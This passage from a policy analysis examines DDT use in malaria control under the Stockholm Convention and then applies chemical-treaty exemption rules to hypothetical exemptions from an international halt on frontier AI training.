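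The third comparison is with South Africa's other malarial provinces. *Epidemiology of malaria in South Africa* (Maharaj, Raman and colleagues) reports that the old drug kept working in those provinces for more than twelve years. One of them, Mpumalanga, stopped using DDT in 1996, as KwaZulu-Natal did, yet KwaZulu-Natal had about two-thirds of the country's cases in 2000. The failing drug probably made KwaZulu-Natal's epidemic worse, but that province was also where the resistant mosquito had reappeared.

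South Africa's health ministry nevertheless gave DDT most of the credit. SouthAfrica.info's *WHO follows SA's lead on DDT* reports the ministry's figures, which show malaria cases falling from 64,868 in 2000 to 7,754 in 2005. It describes DDT spraying as the main element of the joint programme with Swaziland and Mozambique. But *Sustaining control*, a study of that programme, records that the Mozambican teams sprayed bendiocarb, an insecticide of a different class, twice a year. The ministry reported a dramatic fall in malaria across the whole border region, including the part where DDT wasn't used.

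The 1996 switch shows the danger of giving up a working insecticide without checking that its replacement still kills the local mosquitoes. It doesn't show that only DDT could have ended the epidemic. Bendiocarb was available in 2000, but it required funding for two rounds of spraying a year.

### DDT against other sprays and nets

Studies of indoor spraying provide strong evidence that it can reduce malaria, but much less on whether DDT does so better than other insecticides. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of indoor residual spraying on malaria control*, pooled 38 studies covering about 1.17 million people. The odds of infection were 65 per cent lower with spraying, and pyrethroids had the best results.

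Only four of the 38 studies covered DDT alone, and none of those was a randomised trial. Three compared people with and without DDT spraying at one point in time, and the fourth compared malaria patients with people without malaria. Sprayed villages may differ from unsprayed ones in wealth, rainfall or access to clinics. The evidence for the ranking of insecticides is even weaker, because it mostly compares results from different countries and years. Pyrethroids would rank well if researchers had tested them where mosquitoes were still susceptible.

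*Entomological and parasitological impacts of indoor residual spraying with DDT* reports a closer comparison from Madagascar. Two communes received DDT in February 2003 and pyrethroids a year later, while a third received neither. The main malaria mosquito bit people less after spraying. But DDT may still have been active on the walls when the pyrethroids were applied, so even this design cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two insecticides.

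There is better evidence on whether DDT adds any protection to bed nets. In *A cluster-randomised controlled trial of the efficacy of indoor residual spraying*, Pinder, Jawara and colleagues randomly assigned 70 groups of Gambian villages to treated nets alone or to treated nets plus indoor DDT spraying. They followed more than 7,500 children in each of two malaria seasons. Malaria was about equally common with and without DDT (rate ratio 1.04, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.43). DDT may still have a modest benefit, but there was no sign of the reduction of at least 30 per cent that the trial's designers had hoped to detect.

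The result is strong evidence against adding DDT where nearly everyone already has a net. More than 90 per cent of the children in the trial used nets, and the local mosquitoes were still susceptible to the insecticides. The researchers advised considering sprays such as DDT where few people have nets, according to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's announcement, *Combining insecticide sprays and bed nets “no more effective” in cutting malaria*.

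Spraying may also help where mosquitoes have become resistant to the pyrethroids in the nets. *The Evolving Landscape of Malaria Prevention Strategies* cites a pooled analysis from sub-Saharan Africa in which spraying with other classes of insecticide reduced malaria among people who already had nets, while spraying with pyrethroids did not. This supports spraying with an insecticide from another class, which could be DDT or a newer product.

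### When mosquitoes resist DDT

Insecticide resistance is a reason to use DDT only where mosquitoes resist the alternatives but not DDT itself. KwaZulu-Natal met that condition in 2000. Many other places do not, because mosquitoes that resist pyrethroids often resist DDT too. In one Gambian village, DDT killed only 46 per cent of the mosquitoes in a standard test, while pirimiphos-methyl, an organophosphate, killed all of them.

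Some governments stopped using DDT because mosquitoes had become resistant to it. Van den Berg and colleagues report that Ethiopia switched to a pyrethroid in 2009 after its main malaria mosquito became resistant. Namibia moved to other insecticides after resistance appeared in 2020. Most malaria mosquitoes in southern Africa are still susceptible to DDT, but there are signs that resistance is emerging across the region.

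South Africa and Zimbabwe now use DDT partly to keep other insecticides effective. South Africa sprays different houses with different classes of insecticide, and Zimbabwe rotates between classes, so that mosquitoes are less likely to become resistant to any one. This is plausible, but van den Berg and colleagues found too little evidence to tell whether such strategies work. Even if they do, they require several effective classes, which need not include DDT.

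The choice was much narrower when negotiators left out a deadline. Until 2017 the sprays now on WHO's list of prequalified products, meaning those it has checked for safety, effectiveness and quality, came from only two classes, pyrethroids and carbamates such as bendiocarb. Four more classes have since joined them:

- organophosphates (pirimiphos-methyl);
- neonicotinoids (clothianidin);
- meta-diamides (broflanilide);
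- pyrroles (chlorfenapyr).

The number of prequalified sprays rose from 15 in 2004 to 29 in 2024, but many contain the same kind of insecticide, so there is less choice than the total suggests. Of the 27 listed in the GGKP training course, 19 contained only a pyrethroid and so would be of little use against pyrethroid-resistant mosquitoes. DDT is not on the prequalified list.

These dates help test the claim that a deadline would have led to deaths. If DDT use had ended in 2007, as WWF wanted, countries with pyrethroid-resistant mosquitoes would have had few good options. By 2020, the date Switzerland proposed, several new classes of insecticide were on sale. A 2020 deadline would therefore have been much less dangerous than one in 2007, provided countries could pay for the new products. Nobody could have known this in 2000, when negotiators agreed on the text, or even in 2011, when the parties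 argued about the 2020 deadline.

### The price of the newer sprays

Van den Berg and colleagues report that an American aid programme's spraying in 13 African countries cost an average of $7.69 per person protected per year, about a quarter of it for the insecticide. The newest insecticides cost 2.2 to 4.3 times as much as DDT to buy, but using them raises the total cost by only 16 to 24 per cent because wages, transport and equipment make up most of the budget.

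That is $1.05 to $1.50 more per person per year, or roughly $5 to $7.50 for a house with five people. The sum is small for a donor, but a malaria programme with a fixed budget would protect 14 to 20 per cent fewer people if it switched from DDT to the newest sprays. Most budgets are already short. The world spent $4 billion on malaria control in 2023, less than half the estimated $8.3 billion needed, and cuts to American aid in 2025 have made the gap harder to close.

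DDT has cheaper alternatives in some places. Insecticide-treated nets can cost much less per person than spraying, and 77 per cent of the nets delivered worldwide in 2024 contained a second insecticide or an ingredient that helps overcome resistance. Pyrethroid sprays are cheaper than DDT where they still work. These price comparisons leave out the cost of DDT's harm to health and the environment and of destroying old stocks, and nobody has published a full comparison that includes them.

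Alternatives to DDT exist, but the treaty's test is whether the party in question can afford them. South Africa pays for all of its spraying from its own budget, so a poorer country with a generous donor may find the same alternative easier to afford.

### Health in sprayed homes

People in sprayed houses absorb DDT, and it stays in body fat for years. South Africa's government told its parliament that a WHO review published in 2011 had found no concern for the general population, because blood levels in sprayed households were generally below those that might cause harm. Van den Berg and colleagues report that WHO found exposure above the level of potential concern in some areas, particularly for unborn children, breastfed infants and the workers who do the spraying. The two accounts are compatible, since "generally" allows for exceptions, but the government did not mention them.

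*The Pine River Statement*, a review of studies published between 2003 and 2008, describes growing evidence that DDT may be linked to breast cancer, diabetes, poorer semen quality, miscarriage and impaired development in children. These links do not prove that DDT causes these problems, because people with more DDT in their blood may also differ in diet, income or where they live.

In its answer to parliament, South Africa's government also cited findings from Vhembe, a sprayed area of Limpopo province, that weakly link DDT and its breakdown product DDE to allergies. A link this weak could have other causes. It could also understate a real effect, because most people in a sprayed area have probably absorbed some DDT, leaving researchers few unexposed people for comparison.

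The health evidence is a good reason to look for substitutes, but it doesn't settle whether a country should stop spraying today. Substitutes have hazards too. Bifenthrin, one of the approved pyrethroids, met the Stockholm Convention's numerical thresholds for persistence and for building up in living things, according to the GGKP course, though it is unlikely to travel long distances. The case for DDT is strongest during an epidemic that other insecticides can't control, and weakest where malaria is already rare. Spraying there exposes every sprayed household but prevents few infections.

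### Who has a stake in the reviews

India's government has been the largest user of DDT, owns the only company known to make it, and opposed a timeline in 2011. It therefore had both public-health and commercial reasons to keep the permission. South Africa once had a smaller commercial interest. *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* records that the country processed imported DDT into finished insecticide and exported some to other African countries.

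Governments that use DDT also contribute to the expert reviews. According to the BRS Secretariat, the DDT expert group's report draws on countries' answers to a standard questionnaire. Eight of the ten people who wrote the paper by van den Berg and colleagues belong to that group. One works for India's national centre for controlling insect-borne diseases, and another for South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases. People in these jobs know the mosquitoes and the budgets better than outsiders do, but they may find it awkward to contradict their own health ministries.

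Even so, the group does not seem to be protecting DDT. It has narrowed its description of the need over time, and van den Berg and colleagues consider a global phase-out within reach. Self-reporting is a more serious weakness. Some users have failed to report, and a ministry that reports an alternative as unaffordable is largely assessing its own need for DDT. The questionnaire could produce better evidence if ministries had to attach price quotations and resistance test results.

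Donors have tried to change the producer's incentives. By 2024, India's state company had largely moved from DDT to treated nets and a bacterial insecticide, with support from the Global Environment Facility, a fund that helps developing countries carry out environmental treaties. Van den Berg and colleagues believe the fund's support, which also paid for trials of other methods in Africa, played a "pivotal role" in phasing out DDT. One of them works for the convention's secretariat, so they are not neutral, and India had other reasons to cut back. But the company's shift makes India less likely to defend DDT for the sake of jobs or sales.

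They also write that the phase-out could have been faster if countries had received targeted support earlier. If they are right, some of the DDT sprayed since 2004 was avoidable, even though the countries spraying it really needed it. A health ministry that can't afford a substitute needs DDT until somebody helps pay for one. The delay then comes from those who could have paid, who gain nothing from the use of DDT.

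### What need alone would predict

If need alone explained the use of DDT, countries would stop using it when it no longer killed their mosquitoes or when they could afford something as good, and for no other reason. Countries with similar mosquitoes and budgets would make similar choices. If the permission were entrenched, one would expect use to last longest where the government also made DDT, and to continue after DDT had stopped working.

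Ethiopia and Namibia fit the first pattern, because both changed insecticides when resistance appeared. Uganda, which does not fit it, brought DDT back in two districts in 2008, but a High Court order stopped the spraying. Uganda did not resume after the ban was lifted. Either it needed DDT less than the government had thought, or returning to DDT was politically too difficult.

India, where entrenchment should have been most likely, has cut its DDT use more than any other country and planned to stop spraying it altogether from April 2025. But it may have kept spraying DDT against sandflies for some years after the insecticide had begun to fail. India switched to another insecticide in 2016 because the flies were highly resistant, and resistance usually takes time to reach a high level. The government was buying DDT from its own company at the time, so this episode comes closest to entrenchment,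 though a slow health bureaucracy could have caused the same delay.

| Case | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|
| South Africa's return to DDT in 2000 | Need, since pyrethroids had failed and DDT still worked |
| Ethiopia until 2009, Namibia until 2020 | Need, which ended with resistance |
| India's use against sandflies until 2016 | Possibly entrenchment, possibly slow administration |
| India's use against malaria | Mostly need, though the state producer may have delayed the decline |
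| Registered countries that no longer spray | Neither, since most are keeping a reserve or have not got round to withdrawing |
| South Africa today | Need, but of a kind that money and better purchasing could remove |
| Zimbabwe today | Impossible to tell from the published evidence |

South Africa and Zimbabwe are the hardest to judge because neighbours such as Botswana and Mozambique have stopped using DDT. This suggests that southern African countries can control malaria without it, but the neighbours may have had more help from donors or mosquitoes that were easier to kill. Pilot studies of the newest sprays in South Africa had promising results, and the country attributes its delay to high prices and complicated purchasing. Both are real obstacles, but a determined government could simplify purchasing without outside money.

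Zimbabwe cites the price of alternatives and the risk that mosquitoes will become resistant to them. A ministry would give those reasons whether it needed DDT or simply preferred a cheap and familiar product. A donor could test this by offering to pay the extra cost of the newer sprays for a few seasons. If Zimbabwe accepted and stopped using DDT, the obstacle was money. If it refused, it would have to show that the newer sprays did not work on its mosquitoes.

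## What an AI training exemption could take from this model

As of October 2026, no binding international halt on training frontier AI models exists, so training exemptions are still hypothetical. Researchers have drafted treaties that would create a halt, but according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Canada, France, several other countries and ten AI companies have signed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that neither the United States nor China has signed it, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce it.

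### Exemptions in the published drafts

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. FLOP, or floating-point operations, are the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the proposed limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

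MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of such an agreement. In the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) write that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Under the draft, a technical body could grant exemptions, called carveouts, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considered safe. A carveout could allow a training run above the limit, under the body's oversight. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, and each could veto the body's decisions. Scher and colleagues give carveouts no end date and no renewal procedure. The members would review the whole agreement every three years, but a carveout would not depend on the outcome.

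Ending a carveout could be harder than granting one. If withdrawing it counts as a decision of the technical body, either country could veto the withdrawal to protect its own company's permission, and the carveout would continue until both agreed to end it. The text can also be read as letting either country veto a carveout at any time, so that it would last only while both accepted it. The text leaves many details for later, and negotiators would probably settle this one.

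The draft does contain an expiry rule for emergency changes to the training limits. When waiting would be dangerous, the director-general may change the limits immediately, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. This protects members from an overzealous official. But if the two governments disagreed, an emergency tightening would end, while a carveout might continue.

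*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts with the same figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, and its articles on obligations and thresholds include no exemptions. Members would review the limit at least once a year, and an international agency could lift it if the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. A hospital that needed one large training run would have to persuade the members to raise the limit for everyone. If they did, the treaty could end up looser than one with a few narrow exemptions.

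Other proposals outline a system of limits without drafting a treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and infrastructure for a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent runs above a critical threshold. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would agree on limits with its members, which would then make those limits law.

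In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. The older chips would gradually go out of use. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of the group for Mint, suggests that countries could set up internationally governed "scientific preserves" for training-capable chips.

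Neither MIRI's treaty text nor Miotti's has an expiry clause for exemptions. Scher and colleagues take most of their precedents from arms control, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They mention the Montreal Protocol only as a treaty that led the United States to change its domestic law, and they do not draw on the Stockholm or Minamata conventions. The comparison that follows is therefore not theirs, and no negotiators have tested it.

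### The argument for an end date

Under the chemicals treaties, most exemptions with an end date have lapsed. One explanation is that a government that wants more time has to ask for it and justify the request, and one with a weak case may not bother. If AI developers and their governments had to do the same, their exemptions should usually lapse too.

The number of lapsed exemptions supports the first step, although neither COP has refused an extension. It is less clear that exemptions lapsed because holders had to ask for more time. Many users were giving up the chemicals anyway, and DDT use fell steeply without an expiry date. An end date does reliably remove permissions that nobody uses, which would matter more for AI than for chemicals.

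An unused entry in the DDT register does little harm, because DDT is no stronger after ten years. But a permission to use a fixed amount of computing could become more dangerous each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold a year. At that rate, a permission unused for three years would be enough to reach a level of ability that required 27 times as much computing when the permission was granted. The halt would restrict the research behind this trend, but the drafters accept that some progress might continue.

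The harder question is whether AI developers would behave like the users of banned chemicals.

### Whether developers could switch

Many chemical users had something to switch to, and once a substitute works, a government has little reason to ask for more time.

A developer would ask for a training exemption because no permitted model could do the job. If the aim is a more capable general model, the only real substitute is another such model, which the halt would also forbid. A successful run could increase the demand for exemptions, because the first model's usefulness would be the best argument for training a second.

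This objection is weaker for narrow uses. Scher and colleagues would permit research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, if it did not advance general abilities, and people could keep using existing models. A laboratory might reach its goal with a specialised model below the limit, and reviewers could require the laboratory to show that it had tried this. An exemption for a stated medical task would then be much like an exemption for a stated use of a chemical.

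Safety research is a more difficult case. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems in controlling AI to appear only in very advanced systems, so a researcher could sincerely argue that studying one model had shown the need to train a larger one. The exemption would have no natural end, and each renewal would bring the members closer to the systems the halt was meant to prevent. An exemption for testing an existing model would avoid this, because it would not require creating a more capable one.

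### Whether rivals would refuse each other

The governments that asked for extensions under the chemicals treaties had no special power over the decision. But frontier AI development takes place mostly in the United States and China, and under MIRI's draft those two governments would also control the Executive Council. A company with a training exemption would probably have the support of one of the governments deciding whether to extend it.

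An expiry rule would limit that advantage, because the company's government would need its rival's consent to extend the exemption. The rival would have a stronger reason to refuse than any delegate had in 2025. A few more years of mercury switches in Thailand make almost no difference to other governments, but either superpower might see further training by the other as a threat to its security.

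But because an extension needs other governments' consent, each government can trade its approval for another's. Suppose each of two governments gains *v* from extending its own company's exemption and loses *h* when the other's continues. If both refuse, neither gains or loses anything. If both approve, each gets *v* − *h*, so they have a reason to trade whenever *v* is larger than *h*. In the chemicals treaties, *h* was close to zero for most governments, which may help explain why they approved every request. Between two AI rivals, both *h* and *v* could be large.

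This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. Under the draft, the Executive Council could invite other countries to debate but would not have to give them a vote. Two governments could therefore extend both exemptions while the rest of the world shared the risk. If only one company had an exemption to extend, its government could offer something unrelated in return, such as lower tariffs.

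Giving more countries a veto would make such trades harder, because the two governments would have to persuade more countries. It would also let a country block a useful medical training run over an unrelated dispute. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can respond quickly, which matters when the technology changes in months.

The scientific preserves would partly avoid the problem of a company backed by its own government, because the chips would be under international control. A preserve might be safer than a national exemption, but it might also be harder to end, because every government with scientists at the site would have an interest in keeping it open and no rival would gain from closing it.

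Under the chip plan, exemptions would become harder to use as training-capable chips wore out, even without a vote.

### What remains when training stops

Unlike a stock of fire-fighting foam, a trained model does not shrink with use. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with access to the weights can copy them.

Scher and colleagues face this problem with models trained before a halt. They estimate that 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP existed in mid-2025. Because many of these models have openly released weights, Scher and colleagues think it is not feasible to stop people from using them. They propose limiting further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP instead.

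Inspectors would have more control over an exempted model because they would know where its training took place. The technical body could demand saved copies of the model during training and pause the run if it found worrying abilities, which could prevent a dangerous model from being completed. Ending the exemption would not recover finished weights that someone had already taken out of the facility.

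### Reviews at AI's pace

South Korea had to file its report about 25 months before its exemptions expired. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the length of task AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would increase roughly 76-fold in 25 months. If AI could complete one-hour tasks at the time of filing, it could complete tasks that take about two working weeks by the expiry date.

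The table below applies two past rates of progress to periods in the treaties and drafts, to help compare review periods. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, since a successful halt would break the trend. Longer tasks also do not translate directly into greater danger.

| Period | Where it occurs | Growth in task length | Fall in computing needed for the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
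| 1 month | Emergency changes in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months | Preferred notice before a Minamata COP | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | Stockholm filing deadline before a COP; longest gap between reviews in the draft by Miotti | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| 25 months | South Korea's deadline to its expiry date | 76-fold | 10-fold |
| 3 years | Maximum gap between DDT evaluations; reviews in the draft by Scher and colleagues | 512-fold | 27-fold |
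| 5 years | Normal length of a chemical exemption | About 33,000-fold | 243-fold |

The figure of 33,000 should not be taken literally, but even at a small fraction of these rates, evidence from the start of a five-year exemption would be a poor guide to the risks at its end.

South Korea's 25 months gave other governments time to examine the evidence and would have given South Korea time to adjust to a refusal. An AI developer would need much less time to adjust, because it can stop a training run quickly and save the unfinished model. The members could therefore decide on an extension shortly before the exemption expired.

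Shortening the examination would be harder. Under the draft, developers would have to give the technical body their training code, their data and an estimate of the computing they planned to use. A permanent staff could use this information in time, but a conference that met every two years could not. Other deadlines in the draft are already much shorter than those in the chemicals treaties. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site and five days to answer another member's concern.

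Quick reviews are risky because reviewers with two weeks to decide might have to rely on the developer's tests, just as the review of Brazil's ant bait relied heavily on evidence from Brazil. The default matters more when reviewers are short of time. An unfinished review stops the training if the exemption expires without their approval, but the developer gains from every delay if the exemption continues unless they object.

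### One exemption under three rules

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model that designs antibiotics. The run would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit in the drafts and about as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. A thousand Nvidia H100 AI chips would finish it in about 35 days, under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip performance.

This example is invented, and its dates serve only to compare the rules. The halt takes effect on 1 January 2028, and the hospitals' government registers the exemption that day. The members meet every two years, and one meeting opens on 1 December 2031.

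| | Stockholm Article 4 | Minamata Article 6 | DDT rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the exemption begins | Written registration | Registration with reasons | Written notice |
| Deadline to request more time | 1 December 2030 | 1 October 2031 | None, but a report on use every three years |
| Who decides whether it continues | The members, at the December 2031 meeting | The members, at the December 2031 meeting | The holder, unless the members amend the treaty |
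| If the members cannot agree | It ends on 1 January 2033 | It ends on 1 January 2033 | It continues |
| Last possible end date | None | 1 January 2038 | None |

Under the Stockholm rule, any review of the hospitals' case would come too late. Their government could register the exemption without anyone's approval, and the run would be over by early February 2028. The government would not have to justify the exemption until nearly three years later, and then only if it wanted an extension. A Stockholm exemption also normally covers a use without limiting the quantity, so the hospitals could complete about fifty runs of this size on the same chips in five years.

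The smallest fix is to make the exemption cover one run of a stated size, which the members must approve before it begins. The parties to the Montreal Protocol already approved methyl bromide by quantity. Scher and colleagues would also require American and Chinese inspectors to approve monitored runs in writing before training starts. A hospital could not wait two years for a conference, so the members would have to delegate this decision to a permanent body. That body might make mistakes, but it would decide on each run before the model existed.

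The Minamata rule sets a final date, but ten years is a long time for an exemption from a halt. The pause that the chip researchers propose would also last ten years, so the hospitals could be exempt throughout.

A more basic fault is that the end date would apply only to training. The hospitals would finish training in 2028 and could keep using and copying the model after 2038. The members could fix this by applying the end date to the model as well, which would require the holder to delete the weights or put them into supervised storage. Article 6 offers a partial precedent, because the COP considers a party's arrangements for storing mercury and disposing of mercury waste when it decides on an extension.

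With that change, the Minamata rule would suit AI much better. Training the model takes five weeks, but hospitals go on using it, and a substitute may appear during that time. If the computing needed for the same ability kept falling threefold a year, a new model trained at the legal limit could match the hospitals' model by 2029. Even if progress were several times slower, a lawful replacement might be ready before the extension request was due. The hospitals would then have to explain why they still needed the larger model.

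Inspectors would find it hard to verify deletion, because they can measure the foam in a tank but cannot prove that nobody has kept a copy of a file. Keeping the weights in one monitored facility from the start would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and a stolen copy might run on one of them.

Under the DDT rule, the hospitals' government could claim the exemption by sending a notice and keep it until the members amended the treaty. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, every member of the Executive Council must consent to an amendment. If the hospitals were American or Chinese, their government could block any amendment and keep the exemption indefinitely.

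The smallest change is to reverse the default, so that the exemption ends at each three-yearly review unless the members agree that it is still needed. Three years may still be too long, but a government could no longer keep the exemption by blocking a decision.

A defender of the DDT rule could object that this removes its main benefit, which is that one refusal cannot leave people unprotected from disease. Patients with resistant infections could make the same argument for the antibiotic model. This run might well be safe, since DeepSeek-V3 used about as much computing, and Scher and colleagues set their limit low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms.

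Whether an exemption should continue or end when governments disagree depends on who would suffer from a mistaken approval. Indoor spraying of DDT mainly exposes the people it is meant to protect, whereas the halt is based on the belief that a mistake in frontier training could kill people everywhere. Anyone who accepts that danger should want the exemption to end, even though this would sometimes stop a useful model. If the danger seems remote, there is good reason to prefer the DDT default, under which the exemption continues, and perhaps to oppose the halt altogether.
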